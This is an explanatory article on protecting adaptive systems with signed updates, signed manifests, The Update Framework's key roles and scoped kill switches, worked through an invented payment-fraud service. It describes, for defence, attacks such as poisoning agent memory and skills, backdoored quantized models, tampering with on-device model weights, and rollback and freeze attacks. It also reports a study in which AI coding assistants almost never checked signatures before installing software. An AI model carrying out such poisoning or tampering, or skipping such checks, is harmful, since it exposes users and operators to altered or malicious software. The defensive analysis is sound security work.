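# Signed updates and scoped kill switches for systems that keep learning

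## Learning channels and the two ways to protect them

Signed updates and scoped kill switches are two ways to control software that keeps changing after release. A signed update carries a cryptographic value that lets the receiving system check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. A scoped kill switch lets an operator stop one kind of change, or take one changed part out of use, while the rest of the system keeps running.

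Both methods apply to adaptive systems, which are deployed systems whose behaviour changes after release because their model, rules or stored memory change. Examples include spam filters, phone keyboards and fraud detectors. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use the narrower term "adaptiveness" for systems that learn by themselves while in use and so may give a different result for the same input. The definition used here also covers systems that never learn by themselves but receive a new model from their maker every few months. The two kinds look alike to a customer, who in either case may see a payment fail today that went through yesterday.

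Such changes matter because people test and approve a particular version. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models that update their own weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's outputs), lists the evidence a released model file gathers over its life: benchmark results, a review by testers who deliberately attack it, integration tests, and sometimes an outside sign-off. All of this evidence refers to that exact file, so once the file changes, the operator has test results for a model that is no longer running.

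A learning channel is any path by which new weights, rules, features, training data or memories change a deployed system's behaviour. The term is not standard, but security researchers use a similar one for memory. *SkillJack* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that learn from experience, mentions earlier work on "memory write channels".

### Five kinds of channel

The simplest channel is a published model, which a developer trains and releases as a file for other people to build into their products. Google (2025) describes a typical chain in which one team trains a large general model, another trains it further for a particular job, and a third puts the result into an application. The teams often belong to different companies and pass the file along through a model hub, a public repository such as Hugging Face. A shop's support assistant may start answering differently because its supplier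 has downloaded a newer model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), which announced a tool for signing models, noted that the open hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developers had meant to train. A buyer cannot check this by reading the file, because a model's weights cannot be read the way program code can.

A rule or feature file changes a system's behaviour without changing the model. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, runs a model that scores how likely it is that a bot sent each web request. The model reads its inputs from a file of features, the individual traits it uses to make the prediction. Cloudflare regenerates that file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly. This leaves hardly any time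 for a person to look at the file.

On-device training happens on hardware the user holds. Face ID, the face recognition on iPhones, is an everyday example, although it updates stored face data rather than a network's weights. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the phone may keep a new mathematical representation of the face after a successful match and use it for a limited number of further matches. If a match narrowly fails and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds the result to its stored data. None of this data leaves the device, which protects privacy but also means Apple has no update to inspect or sign.

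Pooling updates from many devices, usually called federated learning, falls between the last case and a published model. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) describes a repeating cycle in which selected devices each train the model on their own data and send back the resulting changes, which the operator combines into one shared model. According to *Federated Learning* (2025), Google has used this method to improve next-word and emoji suggestions on Android keyboards without direct access to what people type. This also means that Google cannot look at the typing behind a strange contribution.

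The newest kind of channel is an agent's stored memory or skills. An agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as e-mail or a database, and a skill is a written procedure that it can look up and follow. Some coding agents read an instruction file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at start-up and treat its contents as standing guidance. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the agent cannot tell an entry the user wrote from one that an installed skill inserted, and that the inserted entry usually remains after the skill is removed. Changes to memory or skills leave the model's weights as they were, but the consequences can be as large as those of a new model because, as *Learning by Doing* (2026) observes, agents follow such procedures as instructions, often with tools that can send messages or move money.

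One product may have several channels. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models on Apple devices arrive inside the operating system, while others come as separately packaged test variants or as downloads on demand. It also reports eleven model bundles with a setting that allows retraining on the device. The cryptographic seal on the operating system covers only the models that ship inside it.

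### A fraud service with three channels

The running example is an invented payment-fraud service. It screens card payments for several thousand online merchants and answers each payment with "approve" or "decline". Three things determine the answer.

- A model gives each payment a fraud score. The service's data scientists train a new one every quarter on past transactions that people have labelled as honest or fraudulent.
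- A rule file lists patterns to decline outright, such as large gift-card purchases with cards from a batch that thieves are known to hold. Analysts and automated tools publish a new file every hour.
- Each merchant has a threshold, the score above which the service declines a payment. The service adjusts these thresholds continuously, using reports of fraud and complaints from customers whose payments it wrongly declined.

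The channels are updated at very different rates. Each year the service issues four models and 8,760 rule files. A review panel can spend weeks on a model but at most a few minutes on a rule file. The thresholds have no releases, so a reviewer cannot approve a new one before it takes effect unless the engineers add an approval step.

### Digests, keys and signatures

A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a hash function computes from a file. For the functions in the hash standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it is at most 512 bits long, whether the file holds a few lines of rules or many gigabytes of weights. If a rule file declines gift-card purchases above €200 and somebody changes the figure to €2,000, the file's digest will almost certainly change. NIST also requires that it be infeasible to find two different files with the same digest, so an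 attacker cannot adjust the rest of the file to restore the original digest.

A digest by itself does not protect an update. Anyone able to replace the rule file on its way to the servers could compute a digest of the replacement and send that along too. The receiver needs some way to tell that the digest came from the right people, and a key pair provides it. The pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes the procedure. The signer computes the digest of the data and feeds it, together with the private key, into a signature algorithm. The output is the digital signature, which travels with the data. The receiver computes the digest again with the same hash function and checks it against the signature with the public key. In symbols, with H for the hash function and m for the update:

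s = Sign(private key, H(m))

Verify(public key, H(m), s) = accept or reject

Producing a valid signature requires the private key, but checking one requires only the public key. The fraud service can therefore put the public key on every server that evaluates payments, and a thief who copies it can't use it to forge signatures. But the servers must have the right public key, because if an attacker can replace it with his own, his files will pass every check. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) gives two remedies. Either a certification authority, an organisation that confirms the signer's identity, vouches for the key, or the key is delivered by a separate trusted route.

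Signing a file does not hide its contents, so keeping them secret requires encryption. NIST does not expect the algorithms in that standard to withstand a large quantum computer, which matters for devices that will stay in use for many years. In August 2024, the US Secretary of Commerce approved two more signature standards designed to withstand such a computer, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures*.

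### Four questions about an update

When the 14:00 rule file reaches a server, an operator wants to know who made it, whether anyone has altered it, whether it is current, and whether it is good. Signing helps answer the first three questions.

A signature identifies whoever controlled the private key when the file was signed, but that person may not have written or read the rules. Checking the signature also reveals any later change to the file, about as reliably as security engineering allows. This protection requires the server to perform the check and refuse the file if it fails.

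A valid signature doesn't prove that an update is current, because last Tuesday's rule file will always have one too. The signer also has to include a version number or an expiry date in what they sign, usually in a manifest (the signed list of an update's files and their digests), and the server has to remember what it has already seen. The Update Framework's *Security*, part of an open design for software updates, requires that a system never accept files older than those it has already seen, and that it recognise when something may be blocking new ones.

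A valid signature doesn't show that an update is good. A rule that declines every honest customer can be signed and verified as easily as one that catches thieves. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* makes the same distinction for data that an AI system reads. A signature can prove where the data came from, but not that the content is safe. Similarly, signing a model assures users that they have the developer's model, but even with sound training infrastructure, it doesn't show that the developer trained the model on honest data. Some descriptions of model signing blur this distinction, such as Google's statement that if the training infrastructure is sound, signing guarantees that each user "can trust the model".

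### Five threats

Signatures protect most directly against alteration in transit or storage. On a virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues changed just 16 bytes in the weights file of a model that predicts the user's interactions. The model's answer flipped for seven of eight test inputs and became a tie for the eighth, and the researchers saw no check of the file when it was used. The experiment shows that a check at start-up cannot detect later changes to a file. It isn't evidence that ordinary iPhones are easy to tamper with, because the researchers had first disabled Apple's protections on the test device, and an ordinary iPhone verifies the seal on its system files at start-up.

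An attacker can replay old updates without forging anything. In a rollback attack, he tries to make a system accept an older, validly signed update, such as the rule file from before analysts learned of a stolen batch of cards. In a freeze attack, he withholds new updates, and the system stays on an old one without detecting that newer ones exist. Operators also return to earlier versions deliberately when a new one causes problems, which is called restoration. A server that rejects all older files blocks restoration as well as rollback attacks, so designers have to provide for restoration separately.

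A thief who holds the fraud service's private signing key can issue rules that every server will accept. Cooper and colleagues list key theft among the threats to a signing system, along with the signing of unauthorised or malicious code. The second threat doesn't require theft, because an employee with access to the signing tool could sign such code, or an automated build process might sign whatever it receives.

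Attackers can also act earlier, by poisoning the data a system learns from. FINOS's *Adaptive-learning and continuous-learning exploitation*, an entry in a threat catalogue for the finance industry, describes an adversary who gradually skews a system's behaviour by feeding misleading signals into the outcomes it learns from. Against the fraud service, criminals might make hundreds of small, honest purchases at one merchant until its threshold has loosened, and then begin to steal, without ever touching a file. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes the equivalent for agents, in which an agent's normal process of turning experience into skills produces harmful guidance, though nobody has edited a skill. If the service signs what it has learned, the signature will be valid despite the poisoning.

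Harmful updates can also come from honest mistakes. Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 began when a change to database permissions doubled the size of its feature file. The file would have passed a signature check because it did come from Cloudflare.

Signing therefore protects strongly against alteration and partly against replay, but not against poisoned data, mistakes or a compromised key. It does help with the clean-up, because every signed file has its own digest, which operators can use to name the exact version they want to stop.

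### One bad rule file

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) defines a kill switch as a safety device that immediately halts a running system, and traces the idea to emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. A factory press can stand idle for an hour without hurting anyone, but stopping a fraud-detection service does more harm because customers keep making payments and each one needs a decision.

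Suppose the service screens 100,000 payments an hour and normally catches 240 of the 300 that are fraudulent. At 14:00 an analyst tries to block one batch of stolen cards but publishes a rule that matches every card from a large bank. The rule file has a valid signature, so the service applies it and begins to decline 4,000 honest payments an hour.

If the operators switch off the whole service, they must either decline or approve every payment until it is repaired. Declining everything raises the number of honest customers turned away from 4,000 to 99,700 an hour. Approving everything ends the wrongful declines but lets through the 240 frauds an hour that the service would have caught across all merchants.

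A scoped kill switch stops or bypasses one channel, version, feature, customer group or agent and leaves the rest running. Here the operators use one to reject the 14:00 file and restore the 13:00 file, their last-known-good state, meaning the most recent version they have reason to trust. This ends the wrongful declines, as turning off the whole service would, but loses only one hour's worth of new rules. If the operators also doubt the 13:00 file, they can run without any rule file and use the model and the thresholds as the fallback, the fixed behaviour a system uses while an adaptive part is switched off. To keep the fallback fixed, they would also have to hold the thresholds still. If rules account for 40 of the 240 frauds the service normally catches each hour, running without them lets through 40 more frauds an hour, compared with 240 more if everything is off.

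The figures are invented, but the ranking of the options depends little on them. A full stop is better when the operators cannot tell which channel is at fault, or when the damage has spread through all of them. Some spread is likely even in this small case. Between 14:00 and when someone threw the switch, thousands of honest customers complained about declined payments, and the merchants' thresholds adjusted to those complaints. Withdrawing the rule file does not undo that adjustment.

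## How an update is signed and verified

The 14:00 rule file is a single file, so one digest and one signature cover all of it. A model usually arrives as a folder, which may hold configuration files as well as the weights. A language model's folder may also hold a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. Any of these can change the model's answers, so the signature has to cover the whole folder.

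### From a folder of files to a signed manifest

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out how to sign and verify an update. The steps for the fraud service's April model are as follows.

1. The release system computes a digest of every file in the folder. It can work on many files at once and split a very large file into portions with a digest for each.
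2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest, in a fixed layout so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It ships the folder and the signed manifest together. The signature has a file of its own, so no model format has to change to make room for it.
5. Each receiving server checks who signed the manifest and whether the service accepts models from that signer.
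6. The server checks the signature, computes the digests of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest.
7. It loads the model only if every digest matches.

The identity check in step 5 is easy to neglect. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a malicious model with it, and the signature will be mathematically valid, so the server needs a list of acceptable signers before it reads any files.

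Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the procedure on a small IBM language model. The example signs and verifies the model's folder, then deletes one configuration file and verifies the folder again. The second check fails even though the weights are unchanged.

A publisher could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat points out that users could then mix signed files that do not belong together. Someone could combine the fraud service's April weights with its January configuration, and both signatures would pass. One signature over the whole package prevents this, but a receiver must then process the entire package to check any part of it. With a manifest, a server can check just the files it uses. It should also refuse any file that the manifest doesn't list, because a program that loads everything in the folder would otherwise load files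 an attacker had added.

### What an unforgeable signature guarantees

Cryptographers call a signature scheme unforgeable if an attacker who lacks the private key has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. This must hold even if the attacker knows the public key and has obtained valid signatures on messages of their choice. For common modern key types, the best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 operations, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion operations a second.

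When verification passes, it shows that someone signed this exact manifest with the private key and that each file checked is identical to the one listed. This conclusion depends on attackers being unable to use the private key, on the hash function being secure, and on the server having the right public key. Preventing attackers from copying the private key is not enough, because an intruder who can get the release system to sign files doesn't need a copy.

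### The OpenSSF format and its two kinds of key

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which coordinates security work on freely available software, published a common format for signing models in June 2025. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a signature file that contains the list of files with their digests and a digital signature over the entire list. They also planned an optional section for details such as the model's version or training data.

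The format has three nested layers. The innermost is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement, which is a standard form for signed claims about files. An envelope around it holds the statement and its signature. The outermost layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what a receiver needs to check the signature, such as the public key or a certificate linking that key to its owner.

A company that publishes updates may sign them with a long-lived key, either alone or with a certificate from its internal certification authority. This fits the systems many companies already run, but a leaked key stays dangerous until someone notices the leak and tells every receiver to stop trusting the key.

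Sigstore, an open signing service, avoids keeping such a key. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of 17 practitioners, describes the process. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as the company that runs their e-mail account. Sigstore's certification authority checks the login and issues a one-time certificate that ties a new key to that identity. The signer signs with this key, and Sigstore records the certificate and signature in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. Receivers can still verify the model years later because the log entry shows that it was signed before the certificate expired.

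Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal, but a thief can try to take over the signer's account. An insider with the right login can also obtain a certificate and sign a model. The public log records the signing, but this helps only if somebody at the company watches the log and recognises an entry that shouldn't be there. Sigstore's claim that its log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong.

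### Who signs and who checks

The chip maker NVIDIA is the clearest large adopter of model signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Each signed model has a badge on its web page, and customers can check a download with a free command-line tool and NVIDIA's public certificate.

Two details weaken this a little. First, NVIDIA signs just before publication, whereas CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. Second, NVIDIA instructs customers to download the certificate from the catalogue's own web service, so an intruder who controlled that service could supply a false certificate along with a false model. A customer who had saved the real certificate earlier would notice.

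Elsewhere, adoption has been more tentative. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. Kaggle automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, then verified the signature and displayed the result. Developers have to do nothing extra, but the signature proves only which account uploaded the file. Red Hat distributes its own build of the signing tool, which was still labelled a "Tech Preview" in April 2026 on PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages.

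These reports describe how users can verify a model but do not measure how many do. The closest measurement comes from a study of AI coding assistants, which now install much ordinary software. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, gave assistants copies of six research programs to install. Some copies came with a valid signature or a signed record of how the program was built, and others had material signed by the wrong party. The assistants opened any of this evidence before installing in only nine of 1,920 trials, and they never ran a command to verify it. The most expensive model, at about a dollar a trial, did not check the evidence in any of its trials.

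Six programs are a small sample, and installing software from a local copy differs from downloading a model, but an assistant that never opens a signature gets no protection from it. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant must verify signatures. The fraud service can apply the same idea by building the check into the code that loads a model, so that no engineer has to remember it. Google hopes to have machine-learning frameworks sign and verify models without developers changing their own code.

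### Valid weights, wrong inputs

A check built into the loading code still covers only the files in the manifest. Suppose the fraud service's engineers sign only weights.bin, on the grounds that it contains everything the model has learned. A separate file, preprocess.json, determines how the server turns a raw payment into the numbers the model expects. In this simplified model there are two: the amount in hundreds of euros and the number of payments the card has made in the past hour. The model computes

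z = 0.5 × (amount ÷ 100) + 0.8 × (payments in the past hour) − 4

fraud score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A thief uses a stolen card for a €900 purchase, the card's fourth payment within the hour. z is 4.5 + 3.2 − 4 = 3.7, and the fraud score is 0.98. The merchant's threshold is 0.80, so the service declines the payment.

Now somebody replaces preprocess.json with a version that divides amounts by 10,000, which would be correct if the amounts arrived in cents. The amount contributes 0.045 to the sum instead of 4.5, z falls to −0.755, and the score drops to 0.32, so the service approves the payment. Verification passes on every server because weights.bin hasn't changed. A criminal could cause this failure deliberately, or an engineer could cause it by copying the wrong file.

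The remedy is to list everything that shapes the answer in one signed manifest.

| Entry in the manifest | What its digest fixes |
|---|---|
| weights.bin | The numbers the model learned in training |
| preprocess.json | How a raw payment becomes the model's inputs |
| config.json | The order of the inputs and the settings for running the model |
| Base model (partial updates only) | The exact model to which the update applies |

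The manifest would also include a version number and an expiry date. It can't include the merchants' thresholds, which change continuously. It also doesn't cover the server's own program, which needs a separate signature.

### Binding a partial update to its base

The last row of the table matters when the service sends only part of a model. In May its data scientists want to make the April model less sensitive to large amounts. They send a file of differences, which each server adds to the weights it already has. The file lowers the weight on the amount by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4. The €900 payment would then score 0.94, and the service would still decline it.

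One server missed the April release and still runs January's model, which differs from April's only in that its weight on the amount is 0.3. The server adds the May difference, gets 0.2, and scores the payment at 0.73, so it approves the payment. The difference file is genuine and unaltered, but adding it to the wrong base produces a model that nobody has tested.

If the May manifest includes the digest of the April weights, the server can compare it with the digest of the weights it holds and refuse the update if they differ. A name such as "fraud model, April" is less reliable because two different files can have the same name. Public hubs mostly identify base models by name, if they record them at all. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% had a tag naming a base model. Some of the others were presumably trained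 from scratch and so have no base model. CoSAI notes that publishers can add further properties to the signed statement in the OpenSSF format, so they could include the base model's digest there.

Binding is harder when one party signs a model and another converts it. Many people who run language models on their own computers use a quantized copy, in which each weight uses fewer bits (often four instead of sixteen). A third party usually makes that copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest one could also sign a copy with a hidden backdoor. Their solution is for an independent party to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare digests.

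This works only if both parties get exactly the same bytes, and small differences in how computers round numbers can prevent that. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face. None recorded the compiler and rounding settings needed to repeat the conversion reliably. They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they could not recreate any of the four-bit files. Once they had worked out one compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a standard PC processor. The difficulty of repeating these conversions is therefore due more to poor record-keeping than to any deep obstacle.

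Liu and Tsai recommend that the converter sign a manifest with the digest of the original weights, the conversion recipe, the software environment and any data used to tune the conversion. The tuning data has to be the original file, because when the researchers recomputed it from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using the recomputed version changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the converted model. A perfect match shows only that the converter was honest, because the original model could itself be malicious.

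The fraud service has an easier option because it controls both the signing and the servers. If its servers need a smaller copy of the model, it can make, test and sign that copy once, instead of having each server convert the model after verification.

### Checking at installation and checking at use

A server that verifies the April model when it arrives may reload it after every restart until July. Anyone who gains write access to the disk during those months can change the weights, and a check done only at installation will not detect the change. Encrypting the download does not help, because that encryption protects a model only until it arrives, as Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. OpenSSF therefore recommends checking a model's signature each time someone uses it, including as the starting point for another model.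 CoSAI likewise advises verifying after download and again just before loading.

Even when the check happens just before loading, an attacker can swap the file if the program reads it once to compute its digest and again to load it. It is safer to read the file into memory once, compute the digest of those bytes and load the same bytes. This does not prevent later changes to the memory.

Repeated checks usually take little time. A machine that computes digests at one gigabyte a second needs a twentieth of a second for a 50-megabyte fraud model. The 131-gigabyte Llama 3.1 model in NVIDIA's catalogue takes over two minutes, which may be too long for a server that has to restart quickly. Processing parts of the files in parallel shortens the wait.

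Protecting the checking program is harder, because an intruder who can rewrite the model file may also be able to rewrite the program or replace its public key. Both should be stored where the intruder cannot change them, such as in a read-only part of the system that the hardware verifies at start-up.

### Apple's on-device models

Apple protects its built-in models by keeping them on a sealed system volume. Agyemang and colleagues studied what happens to those models after start-up. They collected 1,137 model files and bundles from six system images and two devices, then edited two of the models on a virtual iPhone.

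The 16-byte edit described earlier overwrote four weights in a 208-byte file. After the edit, the model's output was usually to show a user's most recent interactions instead of grouping related ones. In a model that predicts whether a user will engage with a widget, a 64-byte edit reversed every test prediction. In both cases, the code the researchers inspected did not check the weights.

The researchers had made the system volume writable by jailbreaking the test device, which removes Apple's protections. On a normal iPhone, even an attacker with full administrator rights cannot make the volume writable while the system is running. Restarting the test device restored the seal and the original answers. The researchers also called the models directly and did not see any part of the phone act on a falsified answer. Both edited models were inside the sealed volume, unlike the models that arrive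 as separate downloads.

Agyemang and colleagues did not report the weight edit to Apple because it requires control of the device, so Apple has not publicly judged it. They filed three other reports, one about a crash when loading one of Apple's models and two about leaks of internal information. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because it judged that none of the issues crossed a security boundary. The researchers agreed about the crash.

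They suggest checking a digest of each model file at load time, which they say would have caught all their edits with little overhead. It probably would have, since they altered only the model files. But an attacker who has already broken the phone's start-up protections could also disable the check. The check would be more useful for models outside the sealed volume, where an attacker needs less control to change a file. It would, however, reject any model the phone had legitimately retrained for its owner.

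## Old updates, withheld updates and stolen keys

A model that the fraud service retired months ago still matches its signed manifest. Suppose last October's model ignored how many payments a card had made in the past hour but otherwise worked like April's. For the €900 purchase on a stolen card, z would be 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 and the fraud score would be 0.62. That is below the merchant's threshold of 0.80, so the service would approve a payment that the April model scores at 0.98. To cause this, a thief only has to get the October folder, with its original signature, onto a server that doesn't check whether the model is current.

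### Four attacks on a signed update

Delivering the October model is a rollback attack, because the server has already seen a newer one.

A freeze attack takes even less effort. At 10:00 the analysts publish a rule that blocks a newly stolen batch of cards. An attacker who controls the server's network connection keeps answering the server's update requests with the 09:00 file. Comparing versions doesn't help, because that file is no older than the one the server already holds. The server goes on approving the stolen cards.

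In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that were never current at the same time. Suppose that on 1 April the service moves gift-card fraud detection from the model to the rule file. The attacker lets the April model through but holds back the new rule file. Both files on the server are genuine, and neither is older than the version the server had before, but neither detects gift-card fraud.

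A fast-forward attack exploits the defence against rollback. An attacker with the right stolen keys signs a file and numbers it two billion. The server stores that number and rejects the next genuine rule file, number 8,761, as too old. It would keep rejecting the analysts' files until their numbering caught up, which would take more than 200,000 years at one file an hour.

The Update Framework lists all four, along with cruder attacks such as sending an endless stream of data until the receiver's disk is full.

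### Four roles with separate keys

The framework began in 2009 and grew partly out of the updater for Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) examined the update systems of the time and found that those with signed files all relied on a single key's signature. Anyone who stole that key and could answer requests from a client, the program that fetches updates for a server or device, could install whatever they liked. They proposed dividing the signing among several roles.

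In its current specification, The Update Framework has four main roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file.

| Role | What its file contains | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many of them must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The name, length and digest of each update file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline where practical |
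| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the current snapshot file | Online, signing automatically |

The targets file serves as the manifest. The other files let a client check that the manifest is current and comes from the right people. Every file has a version number and an expiry date.

The division depends on how often each role has to sign. The service might use its root keys once a year, so it can keep them in a safe. It has to sign with the timestamp key many times a day, so it must keep that key on a networked machine, where a thief can reach it more easily. The design therefore gives the timestamp key very little power.

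### The client's checks in order

The client starts with a copy of the root file that came with its software. It notes the time, uses that one time for every expiry check, and goes through the files in this order.

1. Root file. The client asks for the version after its own and repeats this until it finds no newer one. Each new file needs enough signatures from the keys in the previous root file and from its own keys, so an attacker can't substitute his own list. Its number must be exactly one higher than the last, which stops a rollback attack. If the newest root file has expired, the client reports a possible freeze attack.
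2. Timestamp file. The client checks the signature against the keys in the root file. It rejects a version number lower than the last one it accepted (rollback) and a file that has expired (freeze). If the number hasn't changed, there is nothing new to fetch.
3. Snapshot file. Its version number must match the one in the timestamp file, as must any digest given there (mix-and-match). The client checks the signature and expiry date. It also makes sure that no targets file has gone back to a lower version or vanished from the list (rollback).
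4. Targets file. Its version number must match the snapshot file (mix-and-match), and it needs valid signatures and an expiry date in the future.
5. The update. The client downloads no more bytes than the targets file allows and compares the digest, which stops altered files and endless streams.

If a check fails, the client abandons the update and reports the reason. If an attacker sends last October's model to a working server, the model fails the version checks. A newly installed server may have no earlier version numbers to compare, so it relies on the expiry dates and rejects the model because October's timestamp file has expired.

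A programmer who follows step 2 in the published order can miss a freeze attack. The client compares version numbers before it checks the expiry date, and if the number is unchanged, the update ends without an error. An attacker carrying out a freeze would send that unchanged file, so a careful programmer also checks whether the timestamp file already on the server has expired.

None of the steps detects a fast-forward attack by somebody with the right keys, because a very high version number looks like a new release. The framework deals with the attack afterwards, when the operator replaces the keys.

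### What a thief gains from each key

Samuel and colleagues worked out what a thief who has stolen enough keys to sign for a given role could do, assuming the thief can also answer the client's requests. They called the snapshot role "release".

| Stolen keys | Install malicious files | Hide new updates | Mix and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
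| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thief can do no harm with the targets key alone, because a client won't accept a new targets file until the snapshot file lists it, or a new snapshot file until the timestamp file lists that. A thief who has the root keys needs no others, since he can appoint himself to every other role. The analysis leaves out fast-forward attacks, which a thief can start with only the timestamp key by signing a timestamp file with an enormous version number.

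The table may make the targets key look safer than it is in practice. The fraud service publishes rules every hour, so it has to sign a new snapshot file every hour and will probably keep the snapshot key on the same machine as the timestamp key. An intruder on that machine gets both. The service then depends on the targets keys to keep malicious files out, as Samuel and colleagues acknowledge for projects that automate the snapshot and timestamp roles.

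### Expiry dates and devices that go offline

Suppose the fraud service signs a new timestamp file every hour, and each file expires after three hours. An attacker who cuts a server off from new files can hide the freeze for at most three hours. If he has stolen the timestamp key, he can sign fresh timestamps and hide the freeze until the snapshot file expires, perhaps a day later. If he also has the snapshot key, he can hide a new quarterly model until the targets file expires, which might take four months.

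Samuel and colleagues suggest matching each expiry date to how often the file normally changes. They would let a root file last for several years, partly because signing more often puts the root keys at greater risk. For a project whose download sites synchronise daily, they expect timestamp files to last at least a day or two. That would be far too long for the fraud service's rules, since an attacker could withhold 24 rule files in a day.

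Expiry only works if the client has the correct time. An attacker who can set a server's clock back can make an expired file look valid. Clocks are also often wrong without any attack, and the specification leaves open how to handle this.

A device that has been offline for two weeks will hold an expired timestamp even if nobody has attacked it. According to Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, if the software then stops working, an attacker can disable a device just by cutting its connection, but if it only shows a warning, most users will ignore it. If the publisher forgets to renew the timestamp, every user gets errors at once. Sigstore advises renewing two or three times as often as necessary and raising an alert after each failure. It doesn't recommend timestamps for most volunteer-run projects.

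Expiry dates cause less disruption if the operator separates updating from running. The specification requires the client to abandon an update when a file has expired, but lets the software's makers decide what it does next. A fraud server should keep screening payments with the rules it has and alert an engineer, because switching itself off would do more damage than using rules that are a few hours old. When the connection returns, the server can fetch current files and resume updating. A sensor that spends most of the year out of range needs later expiry dates, and its owner has to accept that a freeze can go unnoticed for longer.

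### Requiring several signatures

An operator can also require more than one signature for a role. With a threshold of three out of five, the client accepts a file only if at least three of the five listed keys have signed it. The client counts each key only once, even if the file has several signatures from that key.

Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 0.02 chance of stealing each key, and that each theft is independent of the others. There are ten ways to pick three keys out of five, five ways to pick four, and one way to pick all five, so

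P(at least 3 stolen) = 10 × 0.02^3 × 0.98^2 + 5 × 0.02^4 × 0.98 + 0.02^5 ≈ 0.00008

With a single key, the probability is 0.02, or about 260 times as high.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all five keys are in one office, a burglar may find them together. If the same program generated all the keys, a flaw in it weakens every one, and such flaws have repeatedly affected thousands of keys in use. One administrator may have access to several signers' computers, or a manager may be able to persuade three signers to sign. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a single event exposes all five keys. The probability of losing at least three then rises to about 1%, roughly 130 times the earlier figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event, so adding a sixth and seventh key to the same office would hardly help.

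Samuel and colleagues recommend generating keys with different software and storing them on separate systems with different passwords. They warn that a small organisation with too many keys will tend to store them together, which gives no more protection than a single key.

Thresholds also make signing slower, because several people have to take part. Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles and consider a single key enough for the other two roles. They regard even a two-of-two threshold as an improvement for a small project. Under the same assumption of independence, the probability that a thief would get both keys is 0.0004, but the project couldn't sign if it lost either one. With a three-of-five threshold, the service can lose two keys and still sign. A threshold can't help if three authorised people sign a bad model in good faith.

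### Keeping the rules team away from the models

The analysts who publish rules every hour have no reason to sign models. The targets role can delegate part of its authority to them by listing their keys and the files they may provide, such as rules/*.json. If someone steals the analysts' keys and signs a new models/weights.bin, the client rejects the file because its path is outside the delegation.

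The analysts can delegate further, for example to an automated tool that writes rules about gift cards. They can't pass on more authority than they have, because the client checks the path against every delegation in the chain. If two teams have authority over the same path, the client follows the order listed in the targets file. To withdraw a delegation, the targets role signs a new file that leaves it out.

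Samuel and colleagues tested delegation on a prototype for PyPI, which then held over 8,000 Python libraries. Each library had its own delegated role, so a developer could sign new versions of that library and nothing else. Because the snapshot file had to list every role, it grew to about 1.5 megabytes. Compression reduced it to 460 kilobytes, close to the 446 kilobytes of index data that the existing, unprotected installer downloaded on every run.

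The fraud service's hourly rules conflict with the principle in the framework's specification that a key in automated use must never be enough to approve a file that clients will install. A person could sign every rule file with an offline key, but that would take 8,760 signatures a year, day and night. If the service automates signing, an intruder in its release system may get the rules, snapshot and timestamp keys and be able to issue any rules. Delegation still prevents the intruder from replacing the model. The service can also give the rules' own targets file a short expiry date, so that a freeze affecting rules is detected within hours even if the file covering models is valid for months.

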